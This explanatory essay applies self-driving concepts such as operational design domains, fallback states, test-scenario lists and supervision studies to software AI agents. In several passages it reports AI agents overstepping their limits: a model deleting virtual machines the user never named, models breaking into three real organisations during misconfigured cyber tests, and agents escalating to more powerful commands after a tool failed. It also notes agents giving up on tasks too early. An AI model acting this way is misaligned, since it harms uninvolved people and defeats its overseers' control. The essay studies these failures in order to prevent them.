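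| Failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | A broken sensor | Immediately on detecting it |

The system keeps driving after it asks, and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but not until at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure. It then brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². For a car travelling at v metres per second, the distance from the demand to the stop is therefore at least about

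10v + v² / (2 × 4)

if the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at that limit. At 130 km/h this comes to 524 metres, so the system has to ask at least half a kilometre before the exit. At 60 km/h it comes to 201 metres.

The regulation lists missing lane markings as an unplanned event, but it is not necessarily stricter than J3016 about them. An unplanned event is by definition one that requires a handover, and manufacturers have to declare which types of situation do. A short gap that the system can handle need not be one of them. The fallback manoeuvre also has to work without visible markings, by following a path that takes account of the road and the surrounding traffic, since it would be of little use if it depended on markings that had just disappeared.

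To get approval, a manufacturer must satisfy the testing body, called a technical service, in track tests, public road tests and an inspection of the manufacturer's approach to safety. The inspection is particularly important for conditions the tests don't cover, because the system must recognise "all situations" that call for a handover, and no set of test drives could show that it does.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted them on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and they require manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as number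 185.

The forum's working groups have also been revising their terminology. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a draft amendment to the accompanying global technical regulation that would change "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, another proposal would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in guidance on operating outside the ODD. The second change seems an improvement, because a sudden snowstorm can take a car outside its ODD without anyone breaking a rule.

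### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Officials blamed a substation fire (Fortune, 2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark, some in the middle of the intersection, where other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes requests confirmation that its choice is the safest one. During the power cut, so many cars did this at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts.

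Each request was probably as reasonable on its own as stopping for the empty bag, but there were too many of them. Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff, so as an illustration, suppose 20 staff each answer a request in 30 seconds, which is 40 a minute in total. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and a car that joins the queue after ten minutes will wait 15 minutes.

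Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mobile networks also failed, and that the incident showed the risk of cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo, which had about 1,000 cars in the city, doesn't mention the networks. In both accounts, the cars relied on prompt answers from people, which they could no longer count on when the traffic lights failed. The UN's lane-keeping regulation makes an available driver one of the conditions for switching the system on. By the same reasoning, a driverless taxi's ODD should include the availability of a remote assistant.

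Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. A single car at a dark traffic light can't easily tell a broken bulb from a city-wide failure. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

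A company that runs hundreds of software agents could have the same problem. If its login service fails, each agent may correctly decide to ask for help, and together they would overwhelm the one person who can answer. A shared notice that the service is down would let them wait instead of asking.

### What an agent's ODD would list

The draft UN regulation on autonomous vehicles suggests a format for describing the conditions an agent was designed for. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and other road users. For an agent, the geographic limits would become the systems and accounts in scope, the road characteristics the tools and their versions, and the other road users the people and agents who work on the same files.

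An agent's ODD could contain the following conditions. Ordinary software can enforce part of each, and the agent has to infer the rest.

| Condition | Example of a limit | What software can enforce | What the agent must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and accounts | Only the test copy of a shop's database | Block every other address | Whether the permitted address really leads to the test copy |
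| Tool versions | Version 4 of the build tool | Compare version numbers before starting | Whether the tool behaves as its documentation describes |
| Data types | No medical records | Search for known formats, such as patient numbers | Whether a free-text note describes somebody's illness |
| Permissions | Read everything, change one folder | Refuse changes elsewhere | Whether the user would want a permitted change |
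| Task length | 200 steps or two hours | Count, warn and stop | Whether the remaining work will fit |
| Test or live setting | Test only | Supply only test passwords and close outside connections | Whether a supposed test system has real users |
| Somebody to ask | A reply within ten minutes | Time the reply | Whether the person understood the question |

An agent's limits need not reflect what it is able to do. SAE International notes that manufacturers may also restrict an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management. Similarly, a company might keep an agent away from its payroll even though the agent could process it correctly. An agent that judged its limits by its own abilities would miss this restriction.

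Software should check these conditions throughout the task, not only at the start. The United Nations regulation sets conditions for switching on a lane-keeping system, including suitable road and weather, a successful self-check and a working data recorder. If any of these is no longer met, the system normally has to immediately ask the driver to take over. The program that runs an agent could similarly check the address, version and remaining time before every change the agent makes.

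*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a preprint that proposes a design for agents in large organisations, examines how much such checks can guarantee. It separates properties that hold by construction from those that have to be measured. In the proposed design, every action that passes a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation. This holds only if every route by which an agent can act has a checkpoint, nobody has compromised the keys, and the action carried out is the one the checkpoint verified. The preprint reports no measurements, and many of its other claims are targets. The guarantee also covers only authorisation, so an agent with permission to delete a folder would pass the checkpoint even if the user still needed the folder.

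Narrow limits make it easier to recognise when conditions have gone beyond what a system was designed for. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. SAE International counts them as Level 4, although a Level 3 car on open roads needs far more capable technology. An agent that works in a disposable copy of a project, with no network connection, has a similar advantage because software enforces nearly every limit, and the user can throw the copy away if something goes wrong.

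### Infeasible, out-of-scope and unfamiliar tasks

A task is infeasible if nobody could complete it, and out of scope if somebody could but this agent shouldn't. A task can also be feasible and in scope but so unlike anything the agent has done before that its usual methods are unreliable.

Two impossible tasks in the desktop tests by Shayegani and colleagues involved a swap partition too large for its disk and a YouTube video older than YouTube. In both cases, the agent had enough information to recognise that the task was impossible. On average, agents went ahead 41.3% of the time in those tests, but that figure also covers harmful and ambiguous tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents pursue impossible ones.

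An infeasible task can lead an agent out of scope. For example, when GPT-5.6 couldn't find the virtual machines its user had named for deletion, it deleted work on others. A check that compared each deletion with the approved names would have stopped those deletions.

The opposite error is to give up on a feasible task. In SentinelBench, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up too soon when watching for an event, but it did so less often when an ordinary program did the watching.

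When infeasible tasks are rare, an agent's rejections are also hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, and an agent recognises 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It will reject 16 infeasible tasks and 49 feasible ones, so about three quarters of its rejections will be wrong. This may be tolerable if the agent responds by asking the user a short question, but much less so if it stops and the user finds out the next morning.

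Whether an agent notices that a task is out of scope or unfamiliar probably depends largely on whether the limit produces an error message. Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. An agent gets an explicit refusal when software enforces a limit, but it usually gets no signal when it has to infer the limit, because a command returns the same kind of output on the live database as on the test copy. Moving a limit from the last column of the table to the one before it therefore blocks the action and also gives the agent a much clearer signal that it has reached the edge of its ODD.

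The signal helps only if the agent treats it as a limit. When the graphical disk tool failed in the swap-partition task, agents tried more powerful commands instead. A refusal that reads "this account may not change the live database; ask the owner" is harder to mistake for a technical fault than "connection failed".

### When a test turns out to be real

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

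In this kind of evaluation, a model is asked to attack practice targets, so the evaluation depends on one ODD condition, that the model is in a test setting. In the table's terms, the software that should have enforced this condition didn't, so the models had to infer whether it held. Goujon's guarantee would not have held in these circumstances either, because it assumes a checkpoint on every route out.

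The case can involve either of two failures. A model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise has failed to recognise an ODD exit. A model that realises the company is real and continues has recognised the exit but responded badly, like the agent that called a command insecure and then typed it. The first failure calls for better information about the setting, which wouldn't fix the second.

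An agent in this position could check whether the organisation is missing from its instructions, whether the address lies outside the range it was given, and whether the records show recent activity by many different people. None of these signs is conclusive, since a good simulation imitates a real company, with invented customers and plausible dates. An agent that has worked through many simulations may also have learned to explain such details away.

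Mistaking a live system for a test is much worse than the reverse, because it harms people who never agreed to take part, while the reverse wastes a few minutes and perhaps spoils one test result. Suppose the worse mistake wastes 10,000 minutes of other people's work and asking a question takes 10. By the rule for deciding when to ask, the agent should then ask whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds 0.1%. With stakes like these, the sensible default is to assume that any system is live until something other than its appearance shows otherwise, such as a list of targets from the evaluators.

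Such a default can make a model less useful to test, because evaluators want to know what it would do if it did attack, and it may keep asking whether its target is real. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by giving the model an explicit list of targets and having software block everything else, so that one faulty setting isn't enough to let an attack escape the test environment.

### A minimal risk condition for software

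When an agent recognises that it has left the conditions it was designed for, it has to bring its work to a state that is safe to leave. According to SAE International, the suitable state for a car depends on the vehicle's condition and surroundings, and the choice may take account of the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. An agent has roughly the same choices, since it can finish the work, undo it or stop where it is.

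Suppose an agent is changing how an online shop stores its customers' names. The old version of the shop's program reads one full name per customer, and the new version reads separate first and family names. The agent has a million records to convert one at a time, and it deletes each old entry as it goes. After 600,000 records, it discovers that it is working on the live database, not the test copy.

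| State in which the agent leaves the database | Does the shop work? | Safe to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 records converted, 400,000 not | The old program fails for some customers and the new one for the rest | No |
| All records back in the old form | Yes, with the old program | Yes |
| All records in the new form | Yes, with the new program | Yes, if somebody is ready to switch programs |
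| Both forms stored for every customer | Yes, with either program | Yes, for as long as something keeps the two forms consistent |

Merely stopping would leave the shop in the first state, like a car stopped halfway across a railway line. The car is stationary but not stable, because the danger grows while it stands there. At the shop, new orders keep arriving, and each one may fail or add a record in the wrong form.

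The agent may not be able to undo the change either. If it dropped middle names during the conversion, it can't recover them without a copy of the original data. Storing both forms is safer because it never removes anything the old program needs, so the agent can stop at almost any point. This takes more storage and some extra work, and the agent has to choose it before changing the first record.

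A database can also apply a group of changes as a single unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent's connection drops halfway, the database automatically discards the partial work. But a unit of a million changes may lock other users out while it runs, so engineers often split a large change into batches. Each batch is then safe to interrupt, but an interruption can leave the whole change only partly applied.

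Time limits call for an earlier decision, much like the motorway exit in the UN regulation. Suppose the agent has access to the database for 60 minutes, and undoing work takes half as long as doing it. After t minutes of conversion it needs another t/2 to undo everything, so the last moment at which it can turn back is when

t + t/2 = 60

or 40 minutes. If the whole conversion takes 50 minutes, the agent can go past that point, provided it is confident of finishing. If the conversion takes 70 minutes, the agent has to turn back by minute 40, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Otherwise its access will run out with the database half converted. Ideally it would have made this calculation before starting.

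The fallback also has to keep working after the failure that triggers it. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 4 car loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition. An agent's equivalent might be an undo script that it writes and tests beforehand, which an ordinary program runs if the agent sends nothing for ten minutes. If the script and the agent use the same password, both will fail when it expires.

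Once a system reaches a stable state, somebody still has to find out what happened. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the United Nations regulation requires the hazard lights to stay on until a person turns them off. The car must not move off again without manual input, and the system stays unavailable until the next time somebody starts the engine. An agent could similarly leave a notice describing what it changed, what it undid and what remains, then give up its access and wait for a person to restart it. If it restarted itself after an hour, it might run into the same condition again.

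A user may notice before the agent does that conditions have gone beyond its design, and press a stop button. Stopping the agent instantly may leave the half-converted database that the fallback is meant to prevent. SAE International describes driverless vehicles in which a passenger can pull an emergency lever, after which the system either reaches a minimal risk condition, for instance on a nearby hard shoulder, or stops in its path. An agent's stop button could similarly let the agent reach a safe state first or stop it immediately. The user would normally want the agent to put the database records in order before stopping. If the agent is attacking a real company, an immediate stop is better, because each further step may do more harm than leaving one unfinished.

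## Rare cases in driving tests and in software

A car or an agent can be well within its ODD and still meet something that nobody has tested. For example, a sofa may slide off a trailer on a dry, well-marked motorway. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many kinds, together called the long tail, that one of them turns up fairly often. Developers of automated cars list these situations, test as many as they can, and estimate how much the list leaves out. The estimation methods are easier to apply to software agents than the lists are.

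### Lists of driving scenarios

The oldest lists come from crash records. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) sorted the 5.94 million crashes that US police recorded in 2004 and that involved at least one car, van or other light vehicle into 37 scenarios. Each scenario describes what the vehicles were doing just before the crash, such as "lead vehicle stopped". The five most frequent scenarios accounted for 45% of the crashes. One of the 37 is "other", and the remaining 36 covered 99.4% of the crashes, which left about 36,000 under "other" that year.

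The ranking of crash scenarios depends on what the researchers count. A stopped vehicle ahead was the most frequent scenario, with 975,000 crashes, but it came third in years of healthy life lost, behind loss of control and running off the road. For an older list, General Motors started with 100 scenarios that each made up about 1% of the crash problem, then merged similar ones, leaving 44. A list built that way is unlikely to include scenarios much rarer than one crash in a hundred.

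Crash records also show only what human drivers crash into. People seldom crash because of an empty bag, so the records give no reason to test with one, although a bag can stop a driverless car. A broad scenario can also contain rare cases. "Lead vehicle stopped" covers both a car waiting at a red light and a lorry lying on its side across the lane, and a system that detects the car may miss the lorry.

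Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, started from the driving system instead. For the US road safety agency NHTSA, they wrote an ODD for each of three imaginary features, such as a driverless taxi. They listed the objects and events each feature could meet, and ranked them by how likely they were and how much harm a wrong response would do. This produced 19 OEDR behaviours. Most are familiar, such as responding to pedestrians, animals, school buses and roadworks. Less familiar ones include responding when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals something it had blocked from view, and recognising the edge of the ODD.

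Each test combines an OEDR behaviour with a manoeuvre, a set of ODD conditions and sometimes a fault. In one example, the car merges into the next lane on a straight, dry road in daylight. The lane is empty at first, and the testers add vehicles until there is no room to merge. To add a fault, they might unplug the cable to the GPS antenna after the car has set off.

If an ODD has ten conditions with three settings each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of conditions, and testing 19 behaviours in each would take about 1.1 million tests. At a minute per test, that is more than two years of non-stop driving, without counting different manoeuvres or faults. Thorn and colleagues warn that it may be intractable to identify and test every unusual case.

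They therefore combine three settings. Simulation covers many variations cheaply, a closed track allows controlled tests with a real car, and public roads expose the car to situations that testers did not anticipate. PEGASUS, a European project with 17 partners that included carmakers, suppliers and test laboratories, set out to use the same three settings and to describe scenarios at several levels of detail. For example, a description may begin as "a car cuts in", then give ranges for the speeds and the gap, and finally fix exact values for one test.

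ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) turns this approach into an international standard for motorways and similar roads. It recommends searching for hazards both by analysing the situations that could arise and by examining the system for weaknesses. Agent developers need both methods too. A list of events would include a full disk, but a developer would have to analyse the program around the model to find that the program cuts the disk warning out of long outputs.

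In ISO 34502, a hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it. Other drivers arguably faced such scenarios when they swerved around stopped taxis during the San Francisco power cut, even where nobody crashed. The same applies when a software agent sends a wrong payment and the bank happens to block it. Counting only completed harm would leave out both cases.

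Crash lists and test lists are still largely separate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025) compares national and project systems for classifying the moments before a crash, but doesn't cover test scenarios for automated driving.

### Known and unknown scenarios

No list is complete, so a developer also has to allow for what it leaves out. This is a main concern of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard deals with systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a working radar whose software filters out stationary objects. Faults, such as a radar that stops working, fall under a companion standard, ISO 26262. According to BSI, the British Standards Institution, ISO 21448 covers functions where safety depends on awareness of the situation and that awareness comes from complex sensors. Most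 of the agent failures in earlier sections are of the type ISO 21448 deals with, because the tool and the model ran but the agent misread the result.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A car cuts in with plenty of room | Lane markings disappear on a bend |
| **Unknown** | An oddly shaped trailer that nobody tested, which the system handles correctly | A situation that nobody tested and the system gets wrong |

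The draft standard calls the bottom right-hand cell "Area 3". Nobody can give current examples of the unknown cases in it, because naming one would make it known.

For known scenarios, ISO has developers check sensing, planning and execution, and then the whole system. These steps correspond roughly to the stages of OEDR. For unknown hazardous scenarios, developers have nothing specific to check, so they have to estimate how much risk remains. Driving and simulation turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and engineers can then fix those that are hazardous. Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?*, an explanation on a company website, adds that cars have to be updated when an unknown scenario becomes known.

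A scenario can be unknown even when every part of it is known, as the San Francisco power cut shows. Waymo already knew about dark traffic lights and smaller power cuts, but a city-wide one, in which many cars asked for confirmation at the same time, seems to have been new.

### What a clean record proves

Estimating the remaining risk starts with a simple question about how much a record without failures proves. Let r be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is

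(1 − r)ⁿ

The largest r that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which this equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that value is

r ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the same rule gave the limit of about 2%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to cover

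3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock treat the 275 million miles as a minimum. To measure its death rate to within 20%, a fleet with the human rate would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. By their method, showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer would take about 5 billion miles. The safer the car, the rarer the deaths and the harder its death rate is to measure. Less severe outcomes can be measured with far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a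 lower injury rate, although one estimate is that police reports miss about a quarter of injuries.

Fleets have grown since then. At RAND's non-stop pace, a fleet of 1,000 cars, about as many as Waymo had in San Francisco in December 2025, would drive 275 million miles in about 15 months and 8.8 billion in 40 years. Researchers can therefore learn some things from fleet data that they could not learn from test driving before release, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

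The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Thorn and colleagues point out that a software update can change the cars' performance enough to invalidate earlier test results. Strictly, the count of miles would start again with every release, unless the developer can show that the change didn't affect anything tested in the earlier miles.

For an agent with 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If a company ran the agent 10,000 times a day, that record would be compatible with up to 30 failures a day. The next table shows how many clean runs it takes to support stronger claims, and how long those runs take if 100 copies of the agent run at once and each run lasts ten minutes.

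| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time with 100 copies or cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 runs | 300 runs | 30 minutes |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 runs | 5 hours |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 runs | 2 days |
| At most 1 in 1 million | 3 million runs | 7 months |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |

Someone also has to confirm that the runs had no failures. Road deaths are almost always recorded, but a wrong number in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months. If a reviewer catches only half of an agent's failures, 1,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

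### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

The 3/n rule works for a failure that somebody has defined in advance, such as a death. It doesn't indicate how often an agent will meet a kind of situation that isn't on anyone's list. Statisticians have a separate tool for this, the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N₁ kinds of situation have each appeared exactly once in N observations, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is about

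N₁ / N

Suppose a developer labels the main unusual situation, if any, in each of 10,000 agent runs, and 140 kinds of situation appear exactly once. The chance that the next run contains a new kind is about 140/10,000, or 1.4%.

To see why, suppose that a run picked at random from the 10,000 was the last to arrive. Its situation would have been new only if no other run contained it, which is true of exactly 140 runs, so the chance is 1.4%. The developer can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds of situation exist. With 140 kinds that appeared in only one run, the estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way.

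A rate of 1.4% is fairly high for an agent in regular use. At 1,000 runs a day, about 14 would contain something missing from the log. Repeating the estimate after more runs shows whether testing is lowering the rate. If another 10,000 runs brought the number of kinds seen once to 280, the estimate would still be 1.4%, and the extra runs would have helped little. If the number fell to 70, the estimate would be 0.35%.

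The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides situations into kinds. If "disk full" is one kind, it will soon appear twice. If "disk full while compiling a Rust project on a shared server" is a separate kind, it may appear only once, which raises the estimate. At the other extreme, the 37 crash scenarios cover 5.9 million crashes, so hardly any scenario would appear just once and the estimate would be close to zero, even though drivers still meet new situations. A useful division separates situations that need different responses.

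The estimate also includes harmless new situations, the bottom left-hand cell of the ISO table. To estimate how often new situations cause failures, the developer has to know how often the agent mishandles them. If it mishandles one in ten, they will cause failures in 0.14% of runs, or about one in 700. An agent with that failure rate would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

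### Roads and software

All these estimates assume that future situations will come from the same mixture as past ones, which is a much safer assumption for roads than for software. When Thorn and colleagues ranked driving scenarios for testing in 2018, they could use the 2007 crash list, which described crashes from 2004. A list of website layouts from 2004 would be useless to an agent now. Roads do change, and Thorn and colleagues mention new lane markings and differences in traffic law between states, but most changes are slow.

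If an agent's tools and web pages change substantially every week, old runs soon stop counting as evidence. An agent that makes 1,000 runs a week would never get its bound much below 0.3%, even after years without a failure, because only the latest 1,000 runs would describe current conditions. The agent itself may also change from task to task. According to Wang and colleagues, many agent frameworks assemble a workflow for each request and keep altering it during the task.

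A car also doesn't have to recognise a sofa to avoid it, because any large solid object in the lane is dangerous. Software has no property that marks danger so reliably. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of somebody's thesis. The closest substitute is probably irreversibility, so requiring an agent to ask before irreversible steps also protects against situations that nobody has listed.

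Unlike rare events in ordinary traffic, prompt injections come from people who search for gaps in an agent's training and can revise a text until it works. A clean record against fixed attacks therefore gives no useful bound on the success of new ones. Cars face some deliberate interference too, but ISO 34502 leaves out misuse and cybersecurity, which an equivalent standard for agents could hardly do.

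Software agents are much easier to test than cars on public roads, where testers can't repeat a scenario exactly. A tester can copy an agent a hundred times, restore a machine to its state before a mistake, and run the same task with a newer model. Every failure in an agent's logs can become a permanent test, as long as the log has enough detail to rebuild the situation.

A single replay isn't enough, because models can respond differently to identical inputs. An agent that makes a given mistake 5% of the time needs about 59 replays for a 95% chance of making it at least once. But replays are evidence only about the situations they repeat. A developer who runs 100 tasks ten times each has 1,000 runs but only 100 situations. If all the runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations the agent can't handle is about 3%, and more replays of the same tasks won't lower it.

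Driving simulators have the same limit. ISO 34502 includes guidance on random testing to find unknown critical scenarios. A program that varies speeds and gaps at random can find a dangerous combination that no engineer thought of, but it can't produce a sofa unless somebody has added sofas to the simulator.

### Lists of agent failures

Researchers have begun to make similar lists for agents. A survey by Wang and colleagues divides failures by where they start. Failures inside a single agent may involve reasoning, action, memory or security. Failures between agents may involve how the agents specify the task, plan and divide the work, exchange messages, or decide when to stop. Failures in deciding when to stop include stopping too early and delegating the same work to subagents repeatedly until hitting a limit.

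Gan and colleagues built the AnTrap list of ten traps for phone agents with a method closer to the one used for crashes. They studied recordings of agents working on real devices and sorted the problems by where each one entered the agent's loop.

The two lists don't match well. AnTrap's misread screens would count as reasoning failures in the survey, and its loops resemble failures to stop, but an ordinary pop-up doesn't clearly fit any of the survey's categories because it originates outside the agent and its partners. Police crash reports show how often each kind of crash occurs, but there is no equivalent for agents. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are useful for finding kinds of failure, but they probably over-represent dramatic ones.

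An average score can be misleading if it doesn't reflect how often each problem occurs. AnTrap's average gives each trap equal weight, and the phone agent MAI-UI-8B scores 48.7% on it, against 47.7% for GUI-Owl-7B. When taps missed their targets, however, GUI-Owl-7B completed 59.3% of tasks and MAI-UI-8B 52.5%. When the phone suddenly jumped to another screen, MAI-UI-8B completed 44.5% and GUI-Owl-7B 26.3%. Which agent is better in use depends on which problem is more common on the user's phone. Testers can set how often AnTrap's traps occur, so a developer with good logs could match the test to real conditions.

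A developer with such logs could also predict the extra failures from unusual events by multiplying how often each kind occurs by how much it lowers the success rate. Suppose pop-ups occur in 10% of runs and outdated screens in 3%. In AnTrap, pop-ups lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by about 9 percentage points, and outdated screens lowered it by about 7. Suppose too that 1.4% of runs contain something new, and that this halves the agent's success rate from about 74% to 37%.

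| Event | Share of runs | Drop in success | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 10% | 9 points | 0.90% |
| Outdated screen | 3% | 7 points | 0.21% |
| Unseen kind | 1.4% | 37 points | 0.52% |

Unseen kinds would cause about a third of the extra failures, and no score on a fixed list would include them.

There is little published evidence on whether scores on these lists predict failures in use. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging, because scores on one test often fail to predict scores on another. The detector PIGuard, for example, did well on BIPIA but badly on AgentDojo. Pop-ups also did more harm in PrecogUI's tests than in AnTrap, though the agents and tasks were different. A score is more likely to predict failures in use if the test resembles the work, but developers would have to check this by comparing several agents' rankings on a list with their failure rates on real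 tasks.

Even an unweighted list helps developers decide what to test first. Thorn and colleagues ranked possible faults in a car by multiplying likelihood by severity and dividing by how easily the system can detect the fault. Suppose two faults both score 4 for severity on a scale of 1 to 10. An explicit tool error might score 5 for likelihood and 9 for ease of detection, which gives 5 × 4 / 9 ≈ 2.2. A plausible wrong value might score 2 for likelihood and 1 for ease of detection, which gives 2 × 4 / 1 = 8, so it would rank first even though it occurs less often.

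## How well people watch while the system works

Tests never find every fault, and at Level 2 the driver has to catch whatever the system misses on the road. J3016 calls this supervising, and the driver has to keep doing it even after an hour in which the car has needed no help. A user who approves an agent's commands or reads its log has a similar job. Researchers have studied drivers in this role for years, but the figures for agents are newer and come mostly from one company.

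### Attention at Level 2

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist feature controls steering and speed. The researchers filmed the drivers on motorways and measured how much of their driving time they spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both.

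| Share of time distracted | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the last two weeks, they were more than three times as distracted with it as they had been at the start. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout.

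Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, and one long meal could account for most of that. Group C used it for about 26 hours in all, but its members drove more on motorways and their training emphasised the feature's benefits, so the study can't separate the effects of familiarity, software and training. The study also measured what drivers did with their eyes and hands, but not how many hazards they missed.

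Reagan works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a study of 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. They drove just over 12,000 miles with it in a month. At the time, the car monitored attention only by sensing slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

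The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to alarms fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how the reminders worked but had not become more attentive. Around each reminder, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the sensor was also a poor measure of whether drivers' hands were on the wheel.

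A program that runs a software agent could make a similar check by pausing whenever the user switches to another window. But a user can keep the agent's window open without paying attention to it, just as a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road.

### Crashes an attentive driver could have avoided

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency could tell from the records of 109 such crashes how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than one second before impact, even though they had satisfied the car's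 attention checks.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes crashes to a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that did much of the driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot. NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

These numbers show how supervision fails but not how often, because they leave out the hazards that drivers handled. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla learns mostly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

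Newer systems monitor the driver's eyes instead of the steering wheel. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US accidents, examined two crashes involving one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads.

In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the car's touchscreen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. Each glance at the road reset the alert timer, so the system counted him as attentive. The car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to miss the Honda.

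In Philadelphia the following week, another Ford hit stationary cars, killing two people in them. Its driver was impaired and speeding, and was probably looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another person, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

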